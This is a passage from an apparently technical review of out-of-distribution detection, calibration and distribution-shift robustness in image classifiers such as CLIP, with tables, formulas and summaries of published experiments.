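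| Score | Near outliers (%) | Far outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ASH (simplifies the features, then uses energy) | 78.2 | 95.7 |

The newer method greatly improved detection of far outliers but raised it by only about 2 percentage points for near ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which worked so well for Fort and colleagues, was barely better than guessing on near outliers, so a developer has to test a score on their own network before choosing it.

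### Were the unknown classes really unknown?

For many pre-trained models, the "unknown" classes were part of the pre-training data. The full ImageNet collection includes frogs, ships and trucks, which are among CIFAR-10's classes. It is also the source of SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two sets of near outliers for ImageNet. These tests therefore measure whether a model can detect objects outside its current list of classes, rather than objects it has never seen. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explicitly defines an outlier for CLIP as anything outside the classes the user has named.

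When the outlier classes used for testing also appear in the pre-training data, it's unclear how much this inflates results. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that pre-training on the full ImageNet collection did not help substantially more with outlier classes that were in that collection. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) found that how well networks detected outliers seen in pre-training depended on the pre-training method. Detection was much worse when a linear boundary could not easily separate these outliers in the network's features.

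A detector may also fail to flag an object that the model saw in pre-training. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, their best detector accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, often because the classifier took them for sea lions, one of its 1,000 classes. A similar network that still used the full list of ImageNet categories correctly labelled 92% of the pictures as fur seals. Pre-training can evidently teach the difference, but using it would do little to help a classifier that has a class for sea lions and none for fur seals.

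Many tests also used outlier pictures that contained known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 pictures from each of 12 common test sets. In three of them, Places, Species and SSB-easy, more than half of the pictures showed something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In another set, pictures labelled "striped" often showed zebras, which are one of those classes. A detector that accepts a zebra as familiar is right, but the test counts it as a miss, which penalises better models most. The team therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 outlier pictures that they checked one by one.

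Another test used plain black, white and grey images, like those from a broken or covered camera. ConvNeXt, a modern network, accepted all of them as familiar when it used the Mahalanobis distance, but none when it used the maximum softmax probability. A shop could instead catch such images with a simple check on brightness and contrast.

### Near outliers remain hard

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures are built into the approach, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%, because the network had never needed to tell dogs from cats.

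Low confidence can also mean that a picture fits several known classes. A photograph of a kettle next to a toaster may get a low softmax probability even though both are known classes. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 60% for separating ImageNet pictures with several valid labels from pictures of new classes.

Outlier detection improves slowly as models get larger. Researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and outlier pictures to estimate how well any detector using those features could do. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, pre-trained on web images, the classifier's AUROC on near outliers was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Actual detectors did considerably worse because they had no examples of the outliers.

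The results in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) agree with this. The paper identifies 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, and uses them as outliers. The table shows, for some of the models, the best FPR@95 among the detectors tried, which numbered 21 for each fine-tuned or linearly probed model and seven for each zero-shot model.

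| Model | Pre-training before use on ImageNet's classes | Outliers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | Full ImageNet, with labels | 69.0 |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised, then full ImageNet | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | About 1.7 billion images, without labels | 64.4 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Web images with text | 84.0 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | Web images with text | 71.8 |

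Pre-training helped, but even the best model here missed nearly two thirds of the outliers. With 655 pictures, the margin of error is up to 3.9 percentage points either way, so the top two models are effectively tied. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best detector for each model after seeing the results.

These outliers are unusually difficult because people mistook them for known classes when building ImageNet. EVA02-L accepted only 16.9% of NINCO's pictures and 1.2% of a set of unfamiliar plants. So a modern detector can be very good at catching objects unlike any known class and still miss most close lookalikes.

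Models like CLIP have another option, because a developer can give them the names of things outside the list. The score is then the share of a picture's similarity that goes to the known names:

s(x) = A / (A + B)

Here A is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the known names, and B is the same sum over the extra ones. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to generate about 19,600 names closely related to the known classes, SigLIP 2's FPR@95 fell from 71.8% to 51.3%. With the exact names of the outliers, it was 6.0%. A real user wouldn't have those names, but the result shows that SigLIP 2 can tell the pictures apart when given the right names. A shop that often receives drills by mistake could add "drill" to the extra names.

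### Training with example outliers

Outlier exposure adds pictures of other things to a classifier's training data. The classifier learns the right labels for known pictures as usual, and also learns to spread its probability evenly over the K classes for outliers. The training loss is

L = mean over known pictures of [−log p(y|x)] + α · mean over outliers of [−(1/K) · Σ_c log p(c|x)]

where y is the right label and α sets the weight of the outliers. With ten products, a drill should ideally get a probability of 10% for each.

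The effect of outlier exposure depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues compared it with using the maximum softmax probability after ordinary training. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised AUROC on near outliers from 80.3% to 88.3%. On 200 ImageNet classes, it raised AUROC by 1.5 percentage points for near outliers but lowered it by 1.1 points for far ones.

The outliers used in training need to resemble those that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "other" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A wider range of examples helps. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) reports that detection of unseen skin conditions kept improving as the researchers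 added outlier conditions, up to all 68 they had.

Fort and colleagues raised their AUROC on CIFAR-10's near outliers to 98.7% using only one picture of each outlier class. But the test used those same classes, so the result applies to outliers that a developer can anticipate.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising degraded pictures of known objects. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, it cut accuracy on such pictures by more than 10%, probably because the network had learned to be uncertain about too many kinds of input. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) suggests that the method also damaged the pre-trained features of a CLIP model whose example outliers came from its own pre-training data, since the new training pushed those pictures away from the known classes.

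### Calibration on degraded inputs

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into S groups by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s / N) · |accuracy_s − confidence_s|

where n_s is the number of answers in group s. Suppose a program gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

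A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how calibration changes as pictures get worse. It tested 16 corruptions at five strengths, and expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with strength. The table gives the ECE of ResNet-50 networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures, in percentage points. Half of the corrupted versions had an ECE between the lower and upper quartiles.

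| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, which a developer chooses to make confidence match accuracy on clean pictures, but that number may be wrong for blurred ones. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many runs. An ensemble averages the probabilities of separately trained networks, which tend to disagree on difficult pictures, so the ensemble's confidence falls. Running ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as running one, but Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit with five.

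These networks had no broader pre-training. More recent results for zero-shot models are encouraging, although they come from tests on specialised subjects rather than increasing corruption. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot model averaged 74.3% accuracy and an ECE of 4.4 points over ten datasets. On aircraft types, its accuracy was only 35.9%, but its ECE was 6.6 points, so its confidence had fallen almost as far as its accuracy. ECE was higher on satellite images, at 9.1 points.

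Confidence can also fail to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs also accepted more than 90% of inputs from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task and the same three possible answers, so accepting its inputs may be right if BART answers them correctly.

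A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, or decline to answer. Researchers can calculate ECE from stated percentages in the same way, but for refusals they need to measure both the accuracy of the remaining answers and the number of right answers lost. Suppose a chatbot would get 80 of 100 questions right, but it declines 20, including 12 it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the rest rises to 90%, but users lose eight right answers. Declining a question because it seems harmful is different, since the chatbot may know the answer.

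### When to hand over to a person

Referring an input to a person makes sense if the program's mistakes would cost more, on average, than the check plus the person's mistakes. Suppose a wrong label costs the shop £10, a check costs £1, and the employee gets 2% of labels wrong. A referral then costs £1.20 on average, so the shop should refer any picture for which the program has more than a 12% chance of being wrong.

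This rule works only if the program's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the program is right. If the program reports 95% confidence on blurred pictures but is right only 75% of the time, the shop will accept the program's answers at an average cost of £2.50 each, even though a referral would have cost less than half as much.

When outliers are rare, most of the expense comes from false alarms. In the example with 575 flags, checking them all costs £575 and catches 80 outliers, at about £7.20 each. The shop saves £225 if each missed outlier costs £10, but loses £175 if each costs £5. These totals leave out the employee's mistakes and any other errors that the checks reveal.

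The number of flags can also jump when conditions change. If a new camera makes the detector reject 30% of normal pictures instead of 5%, the 495 false alarms become 2,970. That may be too many for one employee to check, and most of the checks would be wasted if the classifier still labels the pictures correctly. But a sudden rise in flags is a useful warning, and checking a small sample would show whether the classifier has a problem.

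Classifiers can often be wrong even when they are highly confident if many inputs come from classes they weren't trained on. When Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

People can't settle every difficult case either. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to review 2,597 ImageNet pictures that earlier annotators had marked as uncertain or as outside the dataset's classes. The annotators could not agree on a label for 980 of them (38%), even with reverse image searches and suggestions from AI models. If a shop's photograph is too blurred to show what the item is, retaking it will usually help more than asking an employee to look at it.

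## Comparisons of many models on newly collected test sets

A shop's new photographs will differ from its old ones in ways nobody has specified, unlike pictures that software has blurred by a known amount. To study these unspecified changes, researchers collect new labelled pictures of familiar classes and run existing models on both the old and the new set. If one model is less accurate on the new set, the model may be weak or the new pictures may be harder. Comparing hundreds of models helps researchers distinguish between these explanations, because it shows how much accuracy a model of a given quality normally loses.

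### How researchers collected the new pictures

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 pictures, by following ImageNet's original process as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr at around the same time as ImageNet's, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. Models were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set than on the original. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model's from 82.9% to 72.2%.

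Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate pictures, the models almost regained their old scores. Chance can't explain such a loss, since a test of this size has a margin of error of about 1 point. Overfitting was a more plausible explanation, because researchers had spent years adjusting their models to do well on the old test, but it doesn't fit the results. If the models had overfitted, the newest ones should have gained little on the new pictures, whereas each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

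Part of the extra difficulty may come from a statistical error. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who agree that it shows the named class. Recht and colleagues chose new pictures whose frequencies matched ImageNet's, but a handful of votes gives only an estimate of the true frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains that matching such estimates can bias the new set. Suppose ten people vote on each candidate and one picture gets seven votes. If most candidates are poor, the picture's true frequency is more likely to be 60% than 80%. The new pictures could then match ImageNet's estimated frequencies and still be harder to recognise.

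Other test sets differ from ImageNet on purpose.

| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Real objects against random backgrounds, rotated and seen from unusual viewpoints; 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified |

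ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). Its makers downloaded many labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites and kept only those that one ResNet-50 got wrong, so the ResNet-50 scores zero by design. Any other network's score depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 image classifiers on many tests, including ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

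A filtered test may therefore be hard only for the models that existed when it was made. Taori and colleagues mention SWAG, a test of common sense whose makers had filtered its questions in a similar way. When SWAG was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

### Accuracy on the line

On the unfiltered test sets, a model's ImageNet accuracy closely predicted its accuracy on the new pictures. Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for 78 models with standard ImageNet training, and the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

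*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and other kinds of data. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets held for satellite images from later years, with an R² of 0.984. On one remake of CIFAR-10, even simple methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

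The line is straightest when both accuracies are rescaled. An accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model at 98% has little room to improve, and a plot of raw percentages bends near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is about as large as the step from 50% to 84%. Taori and colleagues used a similar function, the logit, which is ln[a/(1 − a)] for an accuracy a.

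Miller and colleagues also gave a simple model in which such a line must appear. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs with label y scatter around the point yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers 1 if θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. For inputs labelled 1, θ·x follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ|θ|, so the classifier's accuracy is

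a = Φ(θ·μ / (σ|θ|))

The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ to γσ. Putting these into the same formula gives the new accuracy a′:

Φ⁻¹(a′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(a) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/|θ|)

If there is no random push (β = 0), the last term disappears and every linear classifier lies exactly on a line with slope α/γ. The classifiers stay close to this line even with the push if the dimension d is large, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ/|θ| is smaller than 0.01 at least 95% of the time.

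If the slope is 0.7, a classifier at 84% accuracy falls to about 76%, and one at 97.7% falls to about 92%. The better classifier loses fewer points, even though the same slope applies to both.

The argument holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier, so a model whose pre-training data contained information about the shift could end up above the line. Real photographs are also far more complicated than two clouds of points. The argument therefore shows how a line can arise, but doesn't prove that the lines observed with real photographs arise this way.

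### Effective robustness

Because better models usually do better on new pictures too, a high score on ObjectNet need not mean that a model copes unusually well with change. Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and β is the fitted line, converted back to percentages. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Gaussian model.)

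Fang and colleagues use ImageNetV2 as an example. A typical model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet scores about 63% on ImageNetV2, a loss of about 12 points. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so one with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 69%. Its effective robustness is the difference between the two ImageNetV2 scores, about 6 points.

That was a large gain by the standards of the time. In tests by Taori and colleagues, a network trained using 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, only slightly less than the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection did slightly worse than expected.

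A model can also have positive effective robustness while being less accurate than an ordinary model on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues tested models on groups of video frames that look almost the same to people, scoring each model on its worst frame in each group. Networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test, but ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ones. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that their accuracy on the worst frames, though poor, was still higher than predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with a remedy and the same model without it.

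### CLIP's original result

CLIP's developers tested it zero-shot on seven test sets with natural shifts, including ImageNetV2 and the four sets in the table. CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. Most of this advantage disappeared when they fitted a classifier to ImageNet's training images.

Part of CLIP's advantage came from the freedom to choose class names. One video test has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks, so a standard model has to combine its classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Giving it each test's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few tests.

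All seven tests used unaltered pictures, so they don't show whether CLIP is also unusually robust to artificial corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C. Taori and colleagues had found only a weak relation between the two kinds of robustness in earlier models. Across models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

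In the street-scene study, scores on artificial corruptions closely tracked scores in real bad weather, but the study compared raw scores, which tend to rise together in better models. Taori and colleagues had removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy predicts, so the two results need not conflict. A gain on a corruption test is therefore weak evidence that a remedy for noise will also help with a new camera.

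### The dispute over the reference set

Shi, Carlini and colleagues argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that the usual measure of robustness is unfair when models were trained on different data. ImageNet's test set resembles the training data of an ImageNet model but not that of a web-trained model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ImageNet model scores 72% on ImageNet, a web-trained model scores 66%, and both score 60% on ImageNetV2. The web-trained model seems more robust because its accuracy drops by 6 points rather than 12. If the comparison started from a test set drawn from the web data instead, the models' scores on it might be reversed, and the ImageNet model would seem more robust.

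Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models when they compared ImageNet models with CLIP-type models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the reference. When the reference was instead a test set made from YFCC, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction β(x, y) satisfies

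logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit x + w₂ · logit y + b

where w₁, w₂ and b come from a fit to many models. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the prediction. The table gives the averages for 14 CLIP-type models trained on 15 million LAION images or fewer, in percentage points.

| Shifted test | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
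| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The ImageNet models and the LAION models each had an average effective robustness of about zero. This is more informative than an overall average near zero, which would mean little because the fit included these models. The fit also improved, and on ImageNet-R the share of variation it explained rose from 22% to 98%. For larger LAION-trained models not used in the fit, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

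OpenAI has not released the training data for its own CLIP, so outsiders can't test that model in this way, and the result for it is inferred from similar models.

Which reference is reasonable depends on what a developer wants to know. ImageNet alone is reasonable for choosing between models with similar ImageNet scores, because if a web-trained model then does much better on sketches, the benefit is real whatever its cause. A web reference alone is suitable for comparing models trained on that web collection, but it gives ImageNet models the same kind of unfair advantage that the ImageNet reference gives web-trained ones.

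Using both references makes comparisons of training methods fairer, but it may remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure. LAION contains many sketches and paintings, so a test set drawn from it probably does too. Accuracy on that test set would then partly reflect skill with sketches, and comparing models with equal accuracy on it would hide a benefit of web training. The two largest changes in the table, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such tests still count as out-of-distribution for models trained on web-sized data.

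The two results are compatible. Web-trained models lose less accuracy on sketches than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score. The evidence from Shi and colleagues suggests that this is because web-trained models are good at a wider range of pictures, not because they have a separate ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Even simple noise can disrupt the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on altered pictures. When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10's test pictures, ordinary accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy pictures. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to vary together, and independent noise disturbs that pattern. When the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the pictures do, ordinary accuracy explained 93%. The Gaussian model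 predicts this difference, because its linear relationship holds if the spread of the data grows by the same proportion in every direction, but not if the spread changes shape.

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found a similar pattern in networks with many of their weights removed. With one standard removal method, accuracy on unaltered images explained 96% of the variation in accuracy under changed brightness, but only 16% of the variation under Gaussian noise. The linear relationship generally did not hold for corruptions that affect fine detail.

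The linear trend between accuracy on familiar and new data also fails under some natural shifts. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models look for tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. Among models that were right 95% of the time at the familiar hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Pre-training on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, pre-trained models followed a different linear trend from models trained from scratch.

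The line can also slope downwards. Suppose the training pictures usually show kettles on stoves and toasters on worktops. A model can then gain accuracy by using the background as a clue, which researchers call a spurious correlation. On pictures of kitchens where the positions are swapped, the models that rely most on this clue will do worst.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined ten pre-trained networks one at a time on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. This pattern disappeared when the team pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. Earlier studies could easily have missed the pattern because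 they usually compared finished models of different designs.

In four of five further datasets, Teney and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate on unfamiliar data. In one dataset, models sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. In such cases, a developer who always keeps the version with the best ordinary accuracy would discard the most robust versions.

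### Groups hidden by the average

From older to newer models, accuracy can rise on a test set as a whole while falling on part of it. Suppose 800 of a shop's 1,000 test pictures show products in their usual place and 200 show them elsewhere. An older model gets 70% of the first group and 60% of the second right, or 68% overall. A newer one gets 85% and 40%, or 76% overall, but it makes 120 mistakes on the out-of-place products, up from 80.

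In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program called OODSelect to search seven standard tests for sets of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They used between 710 and 4,200 models for each test, and checked each set on models that had not been used in the search.

The size of the groups varied widely. In a test of chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 (77%). About a quarter of the pictures in a test of wildlife photographs had a correlation of −0.3 or lower, compared with about 6% in a test of sketches.

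A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, so a negative correlation over 77% of the X-rays could reflect only a small loss of accuracy in better models. For the overall trend to stay positive, accuracy on the other 23% must have risen more than three times as fast as it fell on the 77%. If a better model loses 1 point on the larger group and gains 10 on the smaller, it still gains about 1.5 points overall. A hospital would also need to know how many diagnoses changed.

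The program also chose these groups because they showed a reversal, but the check on unused models makes it unlikely that the reversals were chance. Randomly chosen groups kept the usual positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the groups were not simply the hardest cases. It is often unclear what the examples in a group have in common. The X-ray group had somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68%, against 61% overall), but this difference would not be enough for a doctor to recognise a risky case.

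Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that averaging can produce the upward line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers another explanation, which is that popular tests rarely include shifts in which a misleading clue becomes harmful. Each explanation could be true of different tests.

Zero-shot image-text models did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected groups ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models were not trained on each test's familiar data, so they had less chance to learn its misleading clues. The models may also have already seen all the pictures, since many of these datasets are public.

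### From correlation to cause

These comparisons use existing models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show which of CLIP's features put it above the ImageNet line. An upward line also doesn't prove that raising a model's accuracy on ordinary test data will raise its accuracy on shifted data, because a third factor, such as more varied training data, could raise both.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for measurable properties associated with robustness, and describe their evidence as correlational. No single property best predicted robustness across all models and shifts. For a group of CLIP models, one promising measure was how readily a model changes its answer when software alters the strength of an image's patterns but largely preserves its outlines. But these models were blends of zero-shot and fine-tuned versions in different proportions, so fine-tuning could have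 changed both this sensitivity and the robustness without one causing the other.

Taori and colleagues found that models that coped well with changes in brightness or with Gaussian blur also tended to do better than expected on newly collected pictures. But training models on pictures with altered brightness or added blur gave them little effective robustness on the newly collected ones.

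## Training experiments that trace robustness to the pre-training data

Training experiments can show which of CLIP's differences from a standard ImageNet model make it more robust. Researchers train two models from random starting weights, changing only one factor between them, and test both on the same shifted pictures.

The main limitation of these experiments is the amount of computing they need. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained about 28 models to find out how the sketches and paintings in LAION affect CLIP. This took around 8,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, even though they used one of the smaller versions of CLIP. Most of the results therefore come from models and datasets much smaller than those in use.

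### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, their source, the captions, the wording of the class names when the model is used, and the contrastive loss, which trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions.

Earlier experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues had ruled out the number of pictures as the cause of the robustness. Training on more pictures of the same kind raises a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, which is its accuracy beyond what the line predicts.

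The effect of captions is harder to isolate, because datasets with captions usually contain different pictures from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues needed one set of pictures with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses, so the team could look up the title, description and tags that each photographer had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 pictures, about 36% of ImageNet's training set. The text includes the class name for 94% of them.

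The team trained a CLIP model on these pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same pictures and their labels. On most shifted tests, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network made the team's CLIP model more accurate, but no more robust at a given accuracy.

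The caption model was weak, with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, so a benefit for sketches might have been too small to see. But the team also trained a CLIP model on all of ImageNet, using captions made from the class names, such as "a photo of a kettle". It reached 76.6% on ImageNet and still behaved like an ordinary classifier under distribution shift. These captions contain no more information than a label, so the experiment tests the training method rather than the value of rich text.

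Fang and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, keeping the web pictures and removing most of the language. They started with a network trained on 14.8 million YFCC pictures with SimCLR, a method that uses no text and teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. The web pictures therefore provided the robustness without a language model, although the labels still came from text.

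The wording of class names made little real difference. In more than a hundred tests, the team varied the names and the phrases around them, and even added random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guesses are no less accurate under shift. Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2. Replacing 58% of its answers with guesses lowers those scores to about 31.5% and 26.5%. The caption model also scored 31.5% on ImageNet but 24.0% on ImageNetV2, so the model with guesses seems 2.5 points more robust, even though the guesses only made it worse.

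The contrastive loss didn't explain the robustness either. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive and related methods had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the source of the pictures. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures without paying people to label them. They may also help directly in some cases, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Xue and colleagues attribute some robustness to rich captions. The larger gap in the explanation is how web pictures help. Their variety might teach a model features that work on any kind of picture, or the web might contain many pictures like those in the tests.

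### Removing the pictures closest to the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether CLIP does well on sketches because it has seen nearly the same sketches before. There was reason to suspect it. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was right on up to 69% of the sketches that had a copy in LAION, but on only 35% of those with no close match. (Sketches that people copy around the web may also be easier to recognise.)

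The team measured the similarity s(t, x) between a test picture t and a training picture x by how closely their CLIP vectors point in the same direction. For each test picture, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set:

m(t) = max over x in ImageNet of s(t, x)

They then deleted every LAION picture x for which s(t, x) > m(t) for at least one test picture t. After this, no test picture had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet, so CLIP no longer had the advantage of closer examples.

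They started from a version of LAION without near-duplicates, added ImageNet's training images, and trained a new CLIP model on each pruned set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (201 million in total) | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
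| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Closest to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on it by 5.4 points. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP's lead over such a model shrank from about 36 points to about 31. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of the lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learned features that generalise better because its web data was large and varied.

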